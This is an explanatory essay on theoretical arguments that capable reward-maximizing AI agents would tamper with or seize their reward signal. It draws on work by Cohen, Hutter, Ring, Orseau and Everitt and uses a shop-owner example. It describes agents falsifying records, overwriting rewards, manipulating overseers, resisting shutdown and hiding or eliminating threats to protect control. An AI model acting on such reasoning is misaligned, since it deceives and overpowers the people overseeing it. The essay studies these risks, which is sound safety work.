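# Would sufficiently capable reward maximizers seize control of their reward?

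## What is a reward maximizer, and where does its reward come from?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns from a numerical score called the reward. The agent acts, observes what follows and receives a reward, and over time it learns to act in ways that bring more reward. Researchers have used RL to build programs that defeat people at chess and Go, and developers use it to train most leading AI systems. In an October 2022 essay that The Decoder reprinted, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter described the hope behind RL, which is that if an agent receives reward only when it does what people want, the actions that earn the most reward will be the ones people want.

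Since 2011 a small number of theoretical papers have questioned that hope. Reward must reach the agent through physical apparatus, such as a keyboard, a sensor or computer memory, and a capable enough agent might collect more reward by taking over the apparatus than by doing its task. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) analyses an idealized agent and concludes that it would have a reason to do this. The essay by Cohen and Hutter goes further and predicts that such an agent would compete with humanity for energy and win.

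### An owner, a keyboard and an agent

Suppose a woman owns a small shop and has an AI agent run it. Each evening she looks at how the shop is doing and types a number from 0 to 10 for how satisfied she is. A computer stores the number and passes it to the agent. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes a larger-scale version, which he calls the ultimate example of RL. A person at a computer reports how happy they are with the state of the world, and an AI tries to improve the world by that person's standards.

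The agent starts without instructions for running a shop. It has actions (ordering stock, setting prices, writing to suppliers), observations (sales, messages, images from a camera over the till) and the nightly score. From the record of all three, it learns to predict the later scores that different courses of action lead to, and it picks the course with the best prediction. Its policy is the rule, often a neural network, that determines its next action from what it has observed. A chess program can start with the rules of chess, but nobody has a full set of rules for the real world to give the shop agent, so it has to learn what its actions do and what its scores depend on.

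"Best" here has an exact meaning. In the usual formulation the agent maximizes the expected value of

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

where R₁ is the next score, R₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, the eleventh score from now counts for about 35% as much as the next one; if γ is 0.999, it counts for 99%. The discount factor thus sets the agent's horizon, meaning how far into the future it counts rewards. An agent with a very short horizon, which researchers call myopic, would sell the shop's fittings tonight if that pleased the owner tonight. With a long horizon the same agent would keep the shop in good order for years, because hundreds of later scores depend on it. The length of the horizon matters a good deal to what follows, since taking control of anything requires time and some early sacrifice.

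### How the score reaches the agent

The standard mathematical model of RL is the Markov decision process. The world is in some state, the agent acts, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed reward function assigns a number to that state. The agent can't alter the function, which is part of the mathematics rather than the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) points out that this assumption fails for a general agent on real machines, because the computer that stores the rewards is part of the agent's environment.

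In the shop, the score passes through six links, and the agent could in principle interfere at any of them.

| Link | What normally happens | What the agent could do there |
|---|---|---|
| The shop | Goods sell, and customers come back or stay away | Run the shop well, or run it in a way that only scores well |
| What the owner sees | She reads the accounts and looks round | Falsify the accounts |
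| Her judgement | She decides how satisfied she is | Threaten or manipulate her |
| The typed number | She types 6 | Get hold of the keyboard and type 10 |
| The stored value | The computer writes 6 into its memory | Overwrite the 6 with a 10 |
| The reward signal | A program reads the memory and passes 6 to the agent | Rewrite the program so that it always passes 10 |

As long as nobody interferes, a 6 at the bottom of the table means that the owner at the top is moderately satisfied. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) calls the two ends the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers have in mind, and the observed reward, which is the number the agent receives. A standard RL agent maximizes the observed reward, but its designers care about the intended one and can rely only on the apparatus in between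 to make the two match.

In many current systems, a program takes the owner's place. Developers collect people's ratings of an AI system's behaviour, train a second neural network to predict such ratings, and use its predictions as the reward. This saves much human labour, but the reward is still a number that a computer calculates and writes into memory, where a training procedure reads it.

Everitt and colleagues note that an agent can tamper with its reward only if it acts in the same environment where the computer calculates that reward, so an agent that trains inside a simulation has far fewer ways to tamper. But a bug can still give an agent access to the computer running the simulation. For example, some versions of Super Mario let a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent could use this bug to set the score directly.

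### Gaming the score and tampering with it

Specification gaming means earning reward by an unintended solution while leaving the reward process untouched. Suppose the owner scores the agent on the month's profit, and the agent raises the profit by cancelling roof repairs. The accounts are accurate, and the owner makes her own judgement and types the score herself, but she has rewarded the wrong thing.

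An agent tampers with the reward function when it changes the program or person that turns information about the world into a reward. The shop agent would do this if it rewrote the program to pass on a 10 whatever the owner typed. Everitt and colleagues also count changes to the function's output, so overwriting the stored number is a form of reward function tampering, as is corrupting the human feedback that trains a reward function. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which set out practical research questions for the field, Amodei and colleagues were especially worried about cases with a human in the loop, because they give the agent an incentive to coerce or harm someone.

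An agent that tampers with the inputs leaves the reward function unchanged but feeds it false information. For example, the shop agent might falsify the accounts so that the owner, judging honestly, types a 10. Ring and Orseau describe the general form of this, a hypothetical "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them.

Everitt and colleagues make the idea of tampering with a reward function precise in a small grid world. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds about, and at each time step it receives

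R = θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area).

The designers want diamonds, so they intend θ_diamond = 1 and θ_rock = −1. But each θ value has a tile in the grid, and it flips between −1 and +1 when the agent stands on that tile. With one diamond and one rock in the goal area, the intended function gives a reward of 1 − 1 = 0, while an agent that has set both values to +1 receives 2. The optimal standard agent, reasoning correctly about how to maximize R, therefore sets both values to +1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds.

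The example also shows that the definition depends, awkwardly, on the designers' intentions. Nothing in the mathematics of the grid marks those two tiles as "the reward function", or stepping on them as illegitimate. The same is true of inputs. A robot can turn its head to change its camera's view without objection, but taping a picture of a diamond over the lens is tampering. Everitt and colleagues place the boundary at the range of variation that the designers intended. That settles the clear cases, but it doesn't obviously settle the case of a shop agent that puts the good news at the top of every nightly summary.

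Authors use these terms differently. Amodei and colleagues use "reward hacking" for both gaming and tampering. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats "wireheading", the older name for an agent's taking direct control of its own reward, as a special case of reward hacking. It separates wireheading from gaming because better specification of the reward can fix gaming, while wireheading requires designs in which the agent cannot gain control of its reward signal. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen objects to the term "specification gaming" for his own subject because it suggests that more careful thought about the reward would have avoided the problem. He thinks even a perfectly chosen reward must still pass through something physical.

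"Wireheading" recalls an experiment in which James Olds gave a rat brief electric shocks through an electrode in its brain. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999), he noticed that the rat kept returning to the place where it had last been shocked. Olds and Milner reported the effect in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954), and rats that could turn on the current themselves by pressing a lever did so repeatedly.

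### Two meanings of "reward maximizer"

The phrase "reward maximizer" can mean an agent that plans for reward. Before acting, it predicts how much reward each available action would bring, then takes the one with the highest prediction. But people also use the phrase for any network trained with RL. Training adjusts the network's weights so that actions that preceded high reward become more likely. The resulting network may be very good at earning reward without predicting reward at all.

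If the owner permanently unplugs her keyboard, the planning agent will predict no further reward from running the shop, and it will see promise only in plans that would restart the rewards. A network that was only shaped by past scores would keep ordering stock and setting prices as before. Ordinary chatbots in use are similar to this network. Cohen notes that ChatGPT's users have no way of entering rewards, because the developers supplied them in training.

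We cannot always tell from a program's code whether training has made it a planner for reward. Bengio and colleagues observe that a trained network can plan implicitly, in its learned computation, without any explicit search procedure in its code.

From here on, "reward maximizer" means an agent that picks actions because it expects them to bring the most reward over its horizon. The argument about seizing control concerns this kind of planner. Whether it applies to trained networks is disputed, mainly because the researcher Alex Turner objects that reward shapes a network but doesn't automatically become its goal.

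### The argument in five steps

1. **The agent pursues reward.** It ranks courses of action by the total reward it expects from them over a long horizon. The shop matters to this ranking only so far as it affects the scores.
2. **It learns that it can control the signal.** To run the shop well it has to understand people, computers and accounts, and the same understanding covers the owner, her keyboard and the memory where her number ends up.
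3. **It prefers control.** "Prefers" means only that control comes out higher in the ranking. A guaranteed 10 every evening beats the mixture of 6s and 8s that honest shopkeeping brings.
4. **Control must have protection.** An owner who finds 10s in the memory that she never typed will repair the computer or switch the agent off, and the 10s will stop.
5. **Protection calls for power over people and resources.** The agent has to be able to stop anyone who might interfere, and more energy and equipment can always make the apparatus a little safer.

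Control, protection and power are all instrumental goals here, meaning the agent pursues them because they help it achieve something else. Everitt and colleagues say an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its observed reward. By this definition, an agent that can tamper with its reward process has an instrumental goal to do so, unless the process already gives the maximum reward in every state.

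Support for the five steps is uneven. The analysis by Everitt and colleagues addresses the second and third, but does not try to show that a tampering agent would turn on people. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne add a reason why no observation could lead the agent to abandon the third step. The last two steps rely on reasoning about strategy in a contest between the agent and everyone else. Cohen and Hutter explicitly say this reasoning assumes that an agent could gain so much power and that a sufficiently advanced one would beat humans in a direct contest.

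The argument applies to capable agents in particular because seizing the signal is the better option only when the attempt is likely enough to succeed. Suppose an agent receives an average reward of 7 per evening for honest work. If it tries to seize the signal, it succeeds with probability p and then gets 10 every evening, but if it fails, the owner shuts it down and it gets nothing more. Over a long run of evenings, ignoring any set-up time, the attempt averages 10p per evening, so it beats honest work only if p is greater than 0.7. An agent with a one-in-ten chance of success therefore runs the shop as well as it can. If better skills raise its chance to 0.9, seizing the signal becomes the better option, even though the agent's aim hasn't changed. Bengio and colleagues compare this to a bear cub that performs tricks for fish until it grows into a grizzly strong enough to take the fish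 from its trainer's hands. On this arithmetic, years of good conduct from a weaker agent would be rather weak evidence of how a stronger one would behave.

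## Why would a reward maximizer feed itself false observations?

The third step of the argument is that a reward maximizer would prefer controlling its reward signal to doing honest work. The simplest test case is an agent that can rewrite everything it observes, unopposed and without giving anything up. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau analyzed this case in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), using agents based on AIXI, a theoretical agent whose reward channel had already worried several people.

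### Earlier forms of the worry

Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical ideal of a learning agent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, and that its users could then no longer train it through that channel. Bill Hibbard's *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* credits Hutter with also discussing agents that corrupt the source of their rewards. In his 2005 book on AIXI, Hutter wrote that a sufficiently intelligent agent might manipulate or threaten the people who reward it. He was less worried that AIXI would hack directly into its reward feedback, because he thought hacking was unlikely to help it survive in the long run. He thought AIXI would probably resist, much as most people stay away from hard drugs.

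Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) stated the problem more generally. Dewey began from I. J. Good's theory that an ultraintelligent machine would improve itself repeatedly, in which case the fate of human values would depend on the machine's goals. He argued that, in the real world, RL can only define agents whose goal is to maximize expected reward, which is not a goal people have. He proposed instead an agent that starts out uncertain about what it should value and weighs many candidate utility functions.

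Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, found the same fault in one of his own proposals. He had suggested building AI that values people's long-term life satisfaction and learns to recognize it. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, he conceded that such an AI would get more reward by modifying people to be easier to satisfy. He called this an example of the general problem Hutter and Dewey had described.

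### AIXI

AIXI treats the world as an unknown computer program that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs the agent's observations, including its rewards. AIXI considers every possible program. Before it has observed anything, it gives each program q the weight 2^(−|q|), where |q| is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) traces the inclusion of every program to Epicurus's principle of keeping all hypotheses that fit the evidence, and the weighting to Ockham's preference for the simplest one.

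AIXI learns by eliminating programs that fail to predict what it observes. Suppose only three programs fit everything it has seen, with lengths of 3, 4 and 4 bits (realistic ones would be far longer). Their weights are 1/8, 1/16 and 1/16, which add up to 1/4. If the 3-bit program and one of the 4-bit programs predict a high reward tomorrow, AIXI gives that outcome a probability of (1/8 + 1/16) ÷ 1/4, or 75%. If the high reward arrives, AIXI drops the program that failed to predict it. At every step, AIXI uses these probabilities to choose the action with the highest expected total reward.

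Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can carry out the sum over all programs. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes a procedure whose output eventually settles on AIXI's choice, but it converges extremely slowly and an observer can never be sure that it has finished. Practical approximations exist, and Hutter reports that one learned to play Pac-Man, tic-tac-toe and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. But AIXI mainly serves theorists as a limiting case, and the textbook *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls it the "theoretical gold standard for intelligent behavior". Ring and Orseau use agents of this kind because only an uncomputable agent can be guaranteed to find the best strategy, so if one neglects its task, more intelligence would not have helped.

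### An agent with a delusion box

Ring and Orseau present seven "statements", each backed by an "argument", and say that these are less rigorous than theorems and proofs. Some arguments contain short derivations, while others rely on intuition or a special case. The paper and its companion won the 2011 Solomonoff AGI Theory Prize (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence).

All their agents choose actions by the same rule. Let h be the history so far, meaning every action and observation up to now. Write ha for that history followed by an action a, and hao for the same history followed by the observation o that comes next. The value of an action is

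v(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · v(hao)

where ρ(o | ha) is the probability that the agent gives to observing o after it takes action a. The sum runs over every possible observation. The value of a history is

v(h) = w · u(h) + maxₐ v(ha)

where u(h) is the agent's utility at this step, a number that measures how well things are going by the agent's own standard. The weight w says how much this step counts, and the last term is the value of the best action the agent could take next.

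Each of the two equations uses the other, repeatedly, out to the agent's horizon. Suppose the owner's scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the shop agent looks only one evening ahead. A sale with an even chance of earning 0.9 or 0.5 then has a value of 0.7. If the agent looks two evenings ahead, it adds to each of those scores the value of the best action available the next evening, which may depend on how the sale went.

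Ring and Orseau split the agent's surroundings into an inner environment, which contains the shop and its owner, and a delusion box, which processes whatever the inner environment sends out. Each action combines an ordinary action in the inner environment, such as an order for stock, with a small program that the box runs on the next observation before the agent receives it. At the start, the box passes everything through unchanged, and the agent has to learn from experience that its actions have two parts. For simplicity, the inner environment has no access to the program, so the owner cannot see or undo what the agent has done in the box.

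Four agents face this arrangement. They differ only in their utility and in which future steps count.

| Agent | Utility at a given step | Future steps that count | Uses the box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward received, between 0 and 1 | Every step up to m steps ahead, equally | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when its observations satisfy the goal (at most once), otherwise 0 | All steps, but each step of delay halves the value | Yes |
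| Prediction-seeking | 1 if it correctly predicted its observation, otherwise 0 | Every step up to m steps ahead, equally | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the total weight of the environments that still fit the history | Only the step exactly m steps ahead | Not consistently |

### When the box beats honest work

The reinforcement-learning agent's reward is part of its observation, so the agent can program the box to replace every reward with a 1, the maximum. Whether it should do so depends on how likely it thinks the box is to exist.

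Let P(DB) be that probability and let r̄ be the average reward the agent expects if a box exists and it doesn't use it. An agent that tries to use the box gets 1 per step if there is a box and at worst 0 if there isn't. The value of trying, per step, is therefore at least P(DB). An agent that ignores the box gets r̄ if there is a box and at best 1 if there isn't, so the value of ignoring it is at most

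P(DB) · r̄ + (1 − P(DB)) · 1 = 1 − P(DB) · (1 − r̄).

Trying is certainly better once the least it can be worth exceeds the most that ignoring the box can be worth:

P(DB) > 1 − P(DB) · (1 − r̄).

Collecting the P(DB) terms gives P(DB) · (2 − r̄) > 1, and so

P(DB) > 1/(2 − r̄).

The bounds behind this condition are very loose. They assume that a failed attempt earns nothing and that honest work in a world without a box earns the maximum reward. The inequality is therefore sufficient but not necessary, which is why Ring and Orseau write that the agent uses the box "no later than" when the inequality holds. A less lopsided comparison still assumes that a failed attempt earns nothing, but lets honest work earn r̄ whether or not a box exists. Trying to use the box then has the higher expected reward as soon as P(DB) exceeds r̄.

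| Expected reward without the box (r̄) | P(DB) that is certainly enough, 1/(2 − r̄) | P(DB) that is enough if honest work always earns r̄ and failure earns 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

The right-hand column has the same form as the earlier shop calculation, but in that case the owner shut the agent down if it failed. Here the agent may lose nothing by failing, because it can send a program to the box and order stock in the same action, and the stock still arrives if there is no box. If failure carries no penalty, any chance of a box, however small, makes the attempt worthwhile for an agent that expects less than full reward.

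An owner who gives generous rewards raises the threshold, since an agent that already expects a reward of 0.9 has little to gain, but only a maximum reward at every step would remove the incentive. The threshold also matters less to the argument than its precision suggests. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored its surroundings and that its estimate of P(DB) is "as high as needed". The conclusion then follows almost immediately, as they acknowledge by writing that the agent "trivially" uses the box. They do not show how an agent would find a box or how long this would take.

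The word "delusion" is a little misleading for this agent. It wrote the program that produces the 1s, and it can still form accurate beliefs about the shop. It doesn't need its reward to be accurate, because its utility is the number it receives, wherever the number comes from. Protecting the agent's utility function from change would not help, because the box changes what goes into the function and leaves the function itself intact. Ring and Orseau note that even the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that can rewrite itself, would not keep an agent away from the box.

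### The other three agents

Giving the agent a goal instead of a reward isn't enough to prevent this. Ring and Orseau define their goal-seeking agent's goal by its observations alone, so the agent achieves the goal whenever it observes the right things, even if the box produced them.

This agent values success less the longer it takes, and the box saves time. Suppose the shop agent's goal is to receive a certain series of three reports showing a full recovery in trade. The box can produce the reports in three steps, which gives a value of at least P(DB) · 2⁻³. If actually reviving the shop takes ten steps, honest work has a value of at most 2⁻¹⁰. The box is better whenever P(DB) is greater than 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8%. In general, the condition is P(DB) > 2^(s − l), where s is the length of the shortest series of observations that satisfies the goal and l is the number of steps that real success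 takes. The agent therefore has a strong reason to use the box when a goal takes many steps to achieve but few to fake, even if it thinks a box is unlikely.

The prediction-seeking agent benefits from observations that are easy to predict. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining environments, measured by weight, so the agent makes roughly −log₂ ρ(q) errors before it identifies an environment q with prior weight ρ(q). If the true environment has a prior weight of 1/1024, the agent makes about ten errors before it learns to predict it. But it can learn that it is in *some* environment with a box much sooner, after about three errors if all such environments together have a weight of 1/8. It can then have the box output an endless string of zeros and predict every one of them without ever learning how the shop works.

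The knowledge-seeking agent has the opposite motive, because it gains utility by ruling environments out. It can't learn which of the environments with a box it is in from observations it wrote itself. With the same illustrative numbers, an agent that stayed in the box could not bring the remaining weight below 1/8, while one that studied the inner environment could bring it down towards 1/1024. Ring and Orseau therefore argue that the optimal knowledge-seeking agent does not consistently use the box. Their argument is for a version that already knows which environment it is in, and they only expect the learning version to behave similarly.

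They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, since it alone behaves as designed. That recommendation seems to go further than their argument supports. An agent that behaves as designed is useful only if the design serves somebody. The shop's owner wanted profit, but a knowledge-seeking agent might learn more by setting prices at random. The comparison of the four agents supports the narrower point that the problem arises when utility depends on observations the agent can easily produce for itself. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard responded by calculating utility from the agent's model of the environment instead.

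The three agents that use the box also differ in what they can still observe. The reinforcement-learning agent's observation consists of the reward and everything else. The agent can set the reward to 1 and leave the rest unchanged, so it still receives the accounts, messages and camera images. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace the observations they use to learn about the world, because their utility depends on those observations. Ring and Orseau compare the reinforcement-learning agent to a drug user, except that the agent can still reason and take in information. If Hutter expected AIXI to avoid the drug because of the damage it does, that reason doesn't apply to this agent.

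### When the environment can rewrite the agent

The agents discussed so far have been immortal, so they had nothing to lose by using the box. AIXI cannot represent being mortal, because its equations place it outside the world and assume that it will go on being AIXI. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm raised this as a reason why a wireheading agent might never become superintelligent. They wrote that an agent that does not model itself can't protect or improve its own hardware.

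The companion paper, Orseau and Ring's *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (2011), had begun to make the agent part of its environment by letting it change its own code and letting the environment read that code. This also made agents mortal, since an agent could now alter itself so badly that it could no longer pursue its utility. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes a related puzzle in which an agent is offered an extremely high reward if it turns itself into something that can only ever take one default action. A utility maximizer should accept if the offer is genuine, but will do very badly if it accepts a false one.

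*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* also lets the environment write to the agent's code. Each action now has three parts: a program for the box, an ordinary action, and a proposal for the agent's own code at the next step. The environment then returns the code the agent will actually run. It may return the proposal unchanged, or the owner may have edited or deleted it. The code still runs on an infinitely fast computer outside the environment. Orseau and Ring removed this last idealization in later work, which defined intelligence for an agent that the environment itself computes.

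Under the revised value equation, an agent looking ahead no longer assumes that it will choose the best action at the next step. It works out what its modified code would do and judges the result by its present utility. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt et al., 2016) concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if an agent evaluates the future in this way. "Harmless" here means that the agent won't casually give up its present aims. If its present aim is to get a high number from a delusion box, it will guard that aim as carefully as any other.

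### How the reward maximizer becomes a survival agent

Ring and Orseau introduce a fifth agent, the survival agent, to examine how mortality affects the reinforcement-learning agent. The survival agent has a utility of 1 at each step when its code is still the original code, and 0 otherwise. They argue that, under certain conditions, the optimal reinforcement-learning agent is equivalent to the survival agent.

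The conditions are fairly strict:

- The agent's code can take only two forms. Either it is the original reinforcement-learning program, or the environment has replaced it with a "simpleton" that takes the same action for ever and makes the box output 0.
- The box can pass on everything from the inner environment as information, including the true reward, while showing the agent a different number as its reward. Using the box therefore costs the agent no knowledge.
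- The agent is the optimal, non-learning version, which already knows how its environment works.
- The reinforcement-learning agent and the survival agent have the same horizon.

The argument then runs in two directions. If the original code is intact, the agent programs the box to output 1, so its reward is 1. If its reward is 1, the code must be intact, because the simpleton would have received 0. A reward of 1 and intact code therefore always go together. The agents have the same utility at every step and the same horizon, so they rank all courses of action in the same way. (The paper's two definitions are out of line by one time step, which hardly matters over a long horizon.)

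Suppose the agent's horizon is 100 evenings, the box gives it a 1 every evening, and there is a 1% chance each evening that somebody permanently replaces its code. Its expected total reward is about 63. Cutting the nightly risk to 0.1% raises that to about 95. Doubling the shop's profits adds nothing unless it makes the owner less likely to interfere, because the agent's reward is already at the maximum.

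That exception matters because a survival agent does whatever keeps its code intact. If the owner replaces agents that run shops badly, it will run the shop well. We can infer from the equivalence what the agent's behavior depends on, but not whether that behavior will be hostile, secretive or perfectly helpful.

The argument also depends heavily on the simpleton's output being 0. Suppose the agent could set the box to output 1 permanently, and the box would keep running whatever happened to the agent's code. The agent would then have no reason to protect itself, because its value equation counts rewards that arrive after it is gone. This is the genuine form of the simpleton gambit, and the agent should accept it by its own standard. The agent has a motive to survive only if the rewards would stop without it.

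Ring and Orseau generalize from their special case, writing that optimal reinforcement-learning agents in the real world could "under reasonable circumstances" behave exactly like survival agents, and that learning agents should come to do the same in the limit. They prove neither claim. Real owners have options besides leaving the code alone or installing a simpleton, such as installing a slightly different agent that continues to use the box.

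A survival agent is not necessarily bold either. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the agent's program for one step whenever it takes a particular action, and restores it at the next step. Once the survival agent assigns this environment a high enough probability, it never takes that action again, even if the action has since become safe. It could therefore miss information that would have helped it survive.

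### What the mortal agents might do to stay safe

Ring and Orseau argue that mortality also makes the prediction-seeking agent resemble a survival agent, because losing control of the box would expose it to a world full of surprises. But using the box hides the real world from it, so to watch for danger it must look outside the box and accept some prediction errors. The knowledge-seeking agent needs intact code to keep learning, but its aim does not reduce to survival, because intact code alone brings it no knowledge.

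They think two outcomes are likely for the goal-seeking agent. It might pursue its goal in the inner environment without the box, or it might first look for a safe state and then use the box for long enough to satisfy the goal. They suggest it could reach a safe state "by hiding, by eliminating threats, or by negotiating with the environment".

Those few words are the closest the paper comes to describing a conflict between agents and people. They concern the goal-seeking agent, and the paper gives no calculation to support them or to compare the three methods. It matters which method is easiest and most reliable, because an agent that hides is hard to correct, while one that negotiates may be quite tolerable. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) reviews arguments that agents like AIXI would seek arbitrary power, including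 power over people. Ring and Orseau do not derive such a takeover, and their model includes neither limited resources nor an owner who fights back.

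## Why might an agent conclude that its goal is the reward signal itself?

Ring and Orseau defined their reinforcement-learning agent's utility as the reward it receives, so it uses the delusion box. Someone might object that this definition decides the matter in advance, since a cleverer agent could infer what its designers want from its rewards. Cohen and colleagues analyse an idealized agent whose observations inform it about its goal, and conclude that it can never tell "the message from the referent", meaning the reward from whatever the designers meant it to report.

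### A box that reports how good the world is

Their main example avoids the usual complaints about badly chosen rewards. Suppose a magic box always correctly displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1, where 1 is as good as it could be. We want an AI agent to improve the world, so we show it the number, let it learn how its actions change the number, and have it pick actions that make the number go up.

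The number still has to get from the box into the computer. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen imagines a camera pointed at the box and a program that reads the digits in the image and passes them to the agent as its reward. Even if someone sent the agent economic statistics over the internet instead, some physical system would have to carry them.

The interviewers ask why we can't simply tell the agent to make the world better. Cohen replies that an agent is a program that turns a history of actions and observations into a next action. He has seen no convincing proposal for making such a program do what a sentence means, though he doesn't claim it is impossible. Chatbots now follow written instructions, but they learned to do so partly from people's ratings, so a reward signal shaped how they interpret instructions.

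### Two explanations of the same rewards

To choose well, the agent needs a model of what its rewards depend on. Cohen and colleagues compare a distal model, in which the reward equals the number on the box, with a proximal model, in which it equals the number the camera captures. "Distal" means far from the agent and "proximal" means near it. Cohen took the terms from the problem of distal content, a philosophical puzzle about why a thought can be about a distant object rather than the nearer links in the causal chain, which accompany the thought just as reliably.

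The shop agent faces the same choice. Its nightly score depends on the owner's satisfaction under a distal model, and on the value in the computer's memory under a proximal one. Other models fall in between, such as one in which the score depends on the number the owner types. Cohen likewise mentions a class of models for the box, including one in which the reward equals whatever number travels down a particular wire.

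As long as nobody interferes with the camera, it sees exactly what the box displays, and both models predict every past reward correctly. Bayes' rule shows what the agent can learn from such a record:

odds after the record = odds before it × P(record | proximal) / P(record | distal)

Both models gave the record the same probability, so the fraction equals 1 and the odds don't change. An agent that first thought the distal model 99 times as likely as the proximal one will still think so after 10,000 uneventful evenings of accurate rewards.

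Cohen thinks earlier writers on AI risk assumed that a reinforcement learner would consider only the proximal model, and so missed that both models are viable. In Arbital's *Environmental goals*, designers use a reward button to get an agent to put an apricot on a plate. They have defined or trained the agent to want a particular sensory input, and a capable agent will find ways of getting that input without an apricot. On Cohen's account, the agent may instead start out believing that reward depends on the apricot, and would have to find out otherwise.

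The difference matters because an agent that stayed convinced of the distal model would try to raise the number on the box, which by assumption means making the world better. Cohen treats "the agent believes that reward comes from winning at chess" and "the agent wants to win at chess" as two descriptions of the same thing. So in his terms, a change in what an agent believes about its reward is also a change in its goal.

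### The sheet of paper

The two models make different predictions when the number the camera records differs from the number on the box. The agent can cause this by holding a sheet of paper between the camera and the box. Suppose the box displays 0.6 and the agent writes 1 on the paper. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.6, and the proximal model predicts 1. The camera records the 1, the reading program passes it on, and the agent receives a reward of 1. The agent can no longer believe that its reward always matches the number on the box.

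The result was certain because the box affects the reward only through the camera. Whenever the number on the box differs from what the camera sees, the reward matches what the camera sees. The distal model could be amended so that the reward equals the number on the box unless something blocks the view, and otherwise equals the number on whatever is in the way. But the amended model predicts the same rewards as the proximal one and leads to the same actions.

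Cohen and colleagues write that the agent may conclude that what satisfied us was the sending of the reward itself, and that "no observation can refute that". An observation could refute the camera model, though. If the reading program mistook a 7 for a 1, the agent would learn that its reward doesn't always equal the number in the image. It would then move to a model that places the reward even closer to itself, such as at the number that leaves the reading program. Any reward the agent observes has already passed through the last link, so no observation could refute a model that places the reward there.

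The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes another version of this experiment. An agent gets reward when its camera detects a human smile, and it tests what the reward depends on by gluing a photograph of a smiling person to the camera. An agent would have reason to run either experiment just to learn what its reward depended on, even if it had no intention of cheating, and the result would change what it did afterwards.

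### When is the test worth running?

Whether a rational agent would bother depends on what it expects to gain. The following simplified calculation uses invented numbers and isn't taken from Cohen's work.

Let p be the probability that the agent gives to the proximal model, N the number of future rewards it cares about, r̄ the average reward it gets from honest work, and c the reward it gives up by running the test. If the proximal model is correct, the agent can use what it learns to raise each later reward from r̄ to 1. If the distal model is correct, it has wasted c and goes back to work. Testing therefore pays when

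p · N · (1 − r̄) > c.

Take r̄ = 0.6 and c = 1, so that the test costs as much as one full reward.

| Agent | p | N | Expected gain, p · N · (1 − r̄) | Worth a cost of 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works in the world, long horizon | 0.01 | 10,000 | 40 | Yes |
| Works in the world, short horizon | 0.01 | 5 | 0.02 | No |
| Plays only chess, long horizon | 0.000000001 | 10,000 | 0.000004 | No |

The first agent thinks the proximal model is very probably false, but it should still test the model, because if the model is true, the agent would gain a lot of reward for a long time. This calculation assumes that the test gives a clear answer and that the agent can then secure a reward of 1 every time without opposition, both of which favour testing. Cohen's fifth and sixth assumptions cover opposition from people, namely whether an agent could take control and whether it would win.

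His first four assumptions correspond to parts of the inequality. The agent has to think of the proximal model, or p has no value. It has to weigh gains against costs in roughly this way. Its p can't be vanishingly small, and c can't be large.

Soon after the paper appeared, Cohen estimated how likely each of the paper's assumptions was to fail for a given share of agents, supposing that at least ten groups ran extremely advanced agents without trying to avoid his argument. He deliberately erred towards optimism, so his actual credences in failure are lower than these estimates.

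| Assumption | Cohen's optimistic credence that it fails |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as people do | 10% that it fails for at least 5% of agents |
| 2. The agent plans rationally when deciding what to learn | 40% for at least 40% of agents; 10% for at least 80%; 5% for at least 90% |
| 3. The agent has no large built-in bias towards the distal model | 25% for at least 35% of agents; 10% for at least 75%; 3% for at least 90% |
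| 4. A test that separates the models is cheap | 30% for at least 30% of agents; 10% for at least 70%; 3% for at least 90% |

These figures are Cohen's own judgements and are not based on data. He expects exceptions, since he allows a 40% chance that the second assumption fails for two in five agents. This does little to reassure him, because the other agents would remain. Even his optimistic figures give only a 10% chance that every one of these agents breaks at least one of the six assumptions.

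### Would the agent think of the camera at all?

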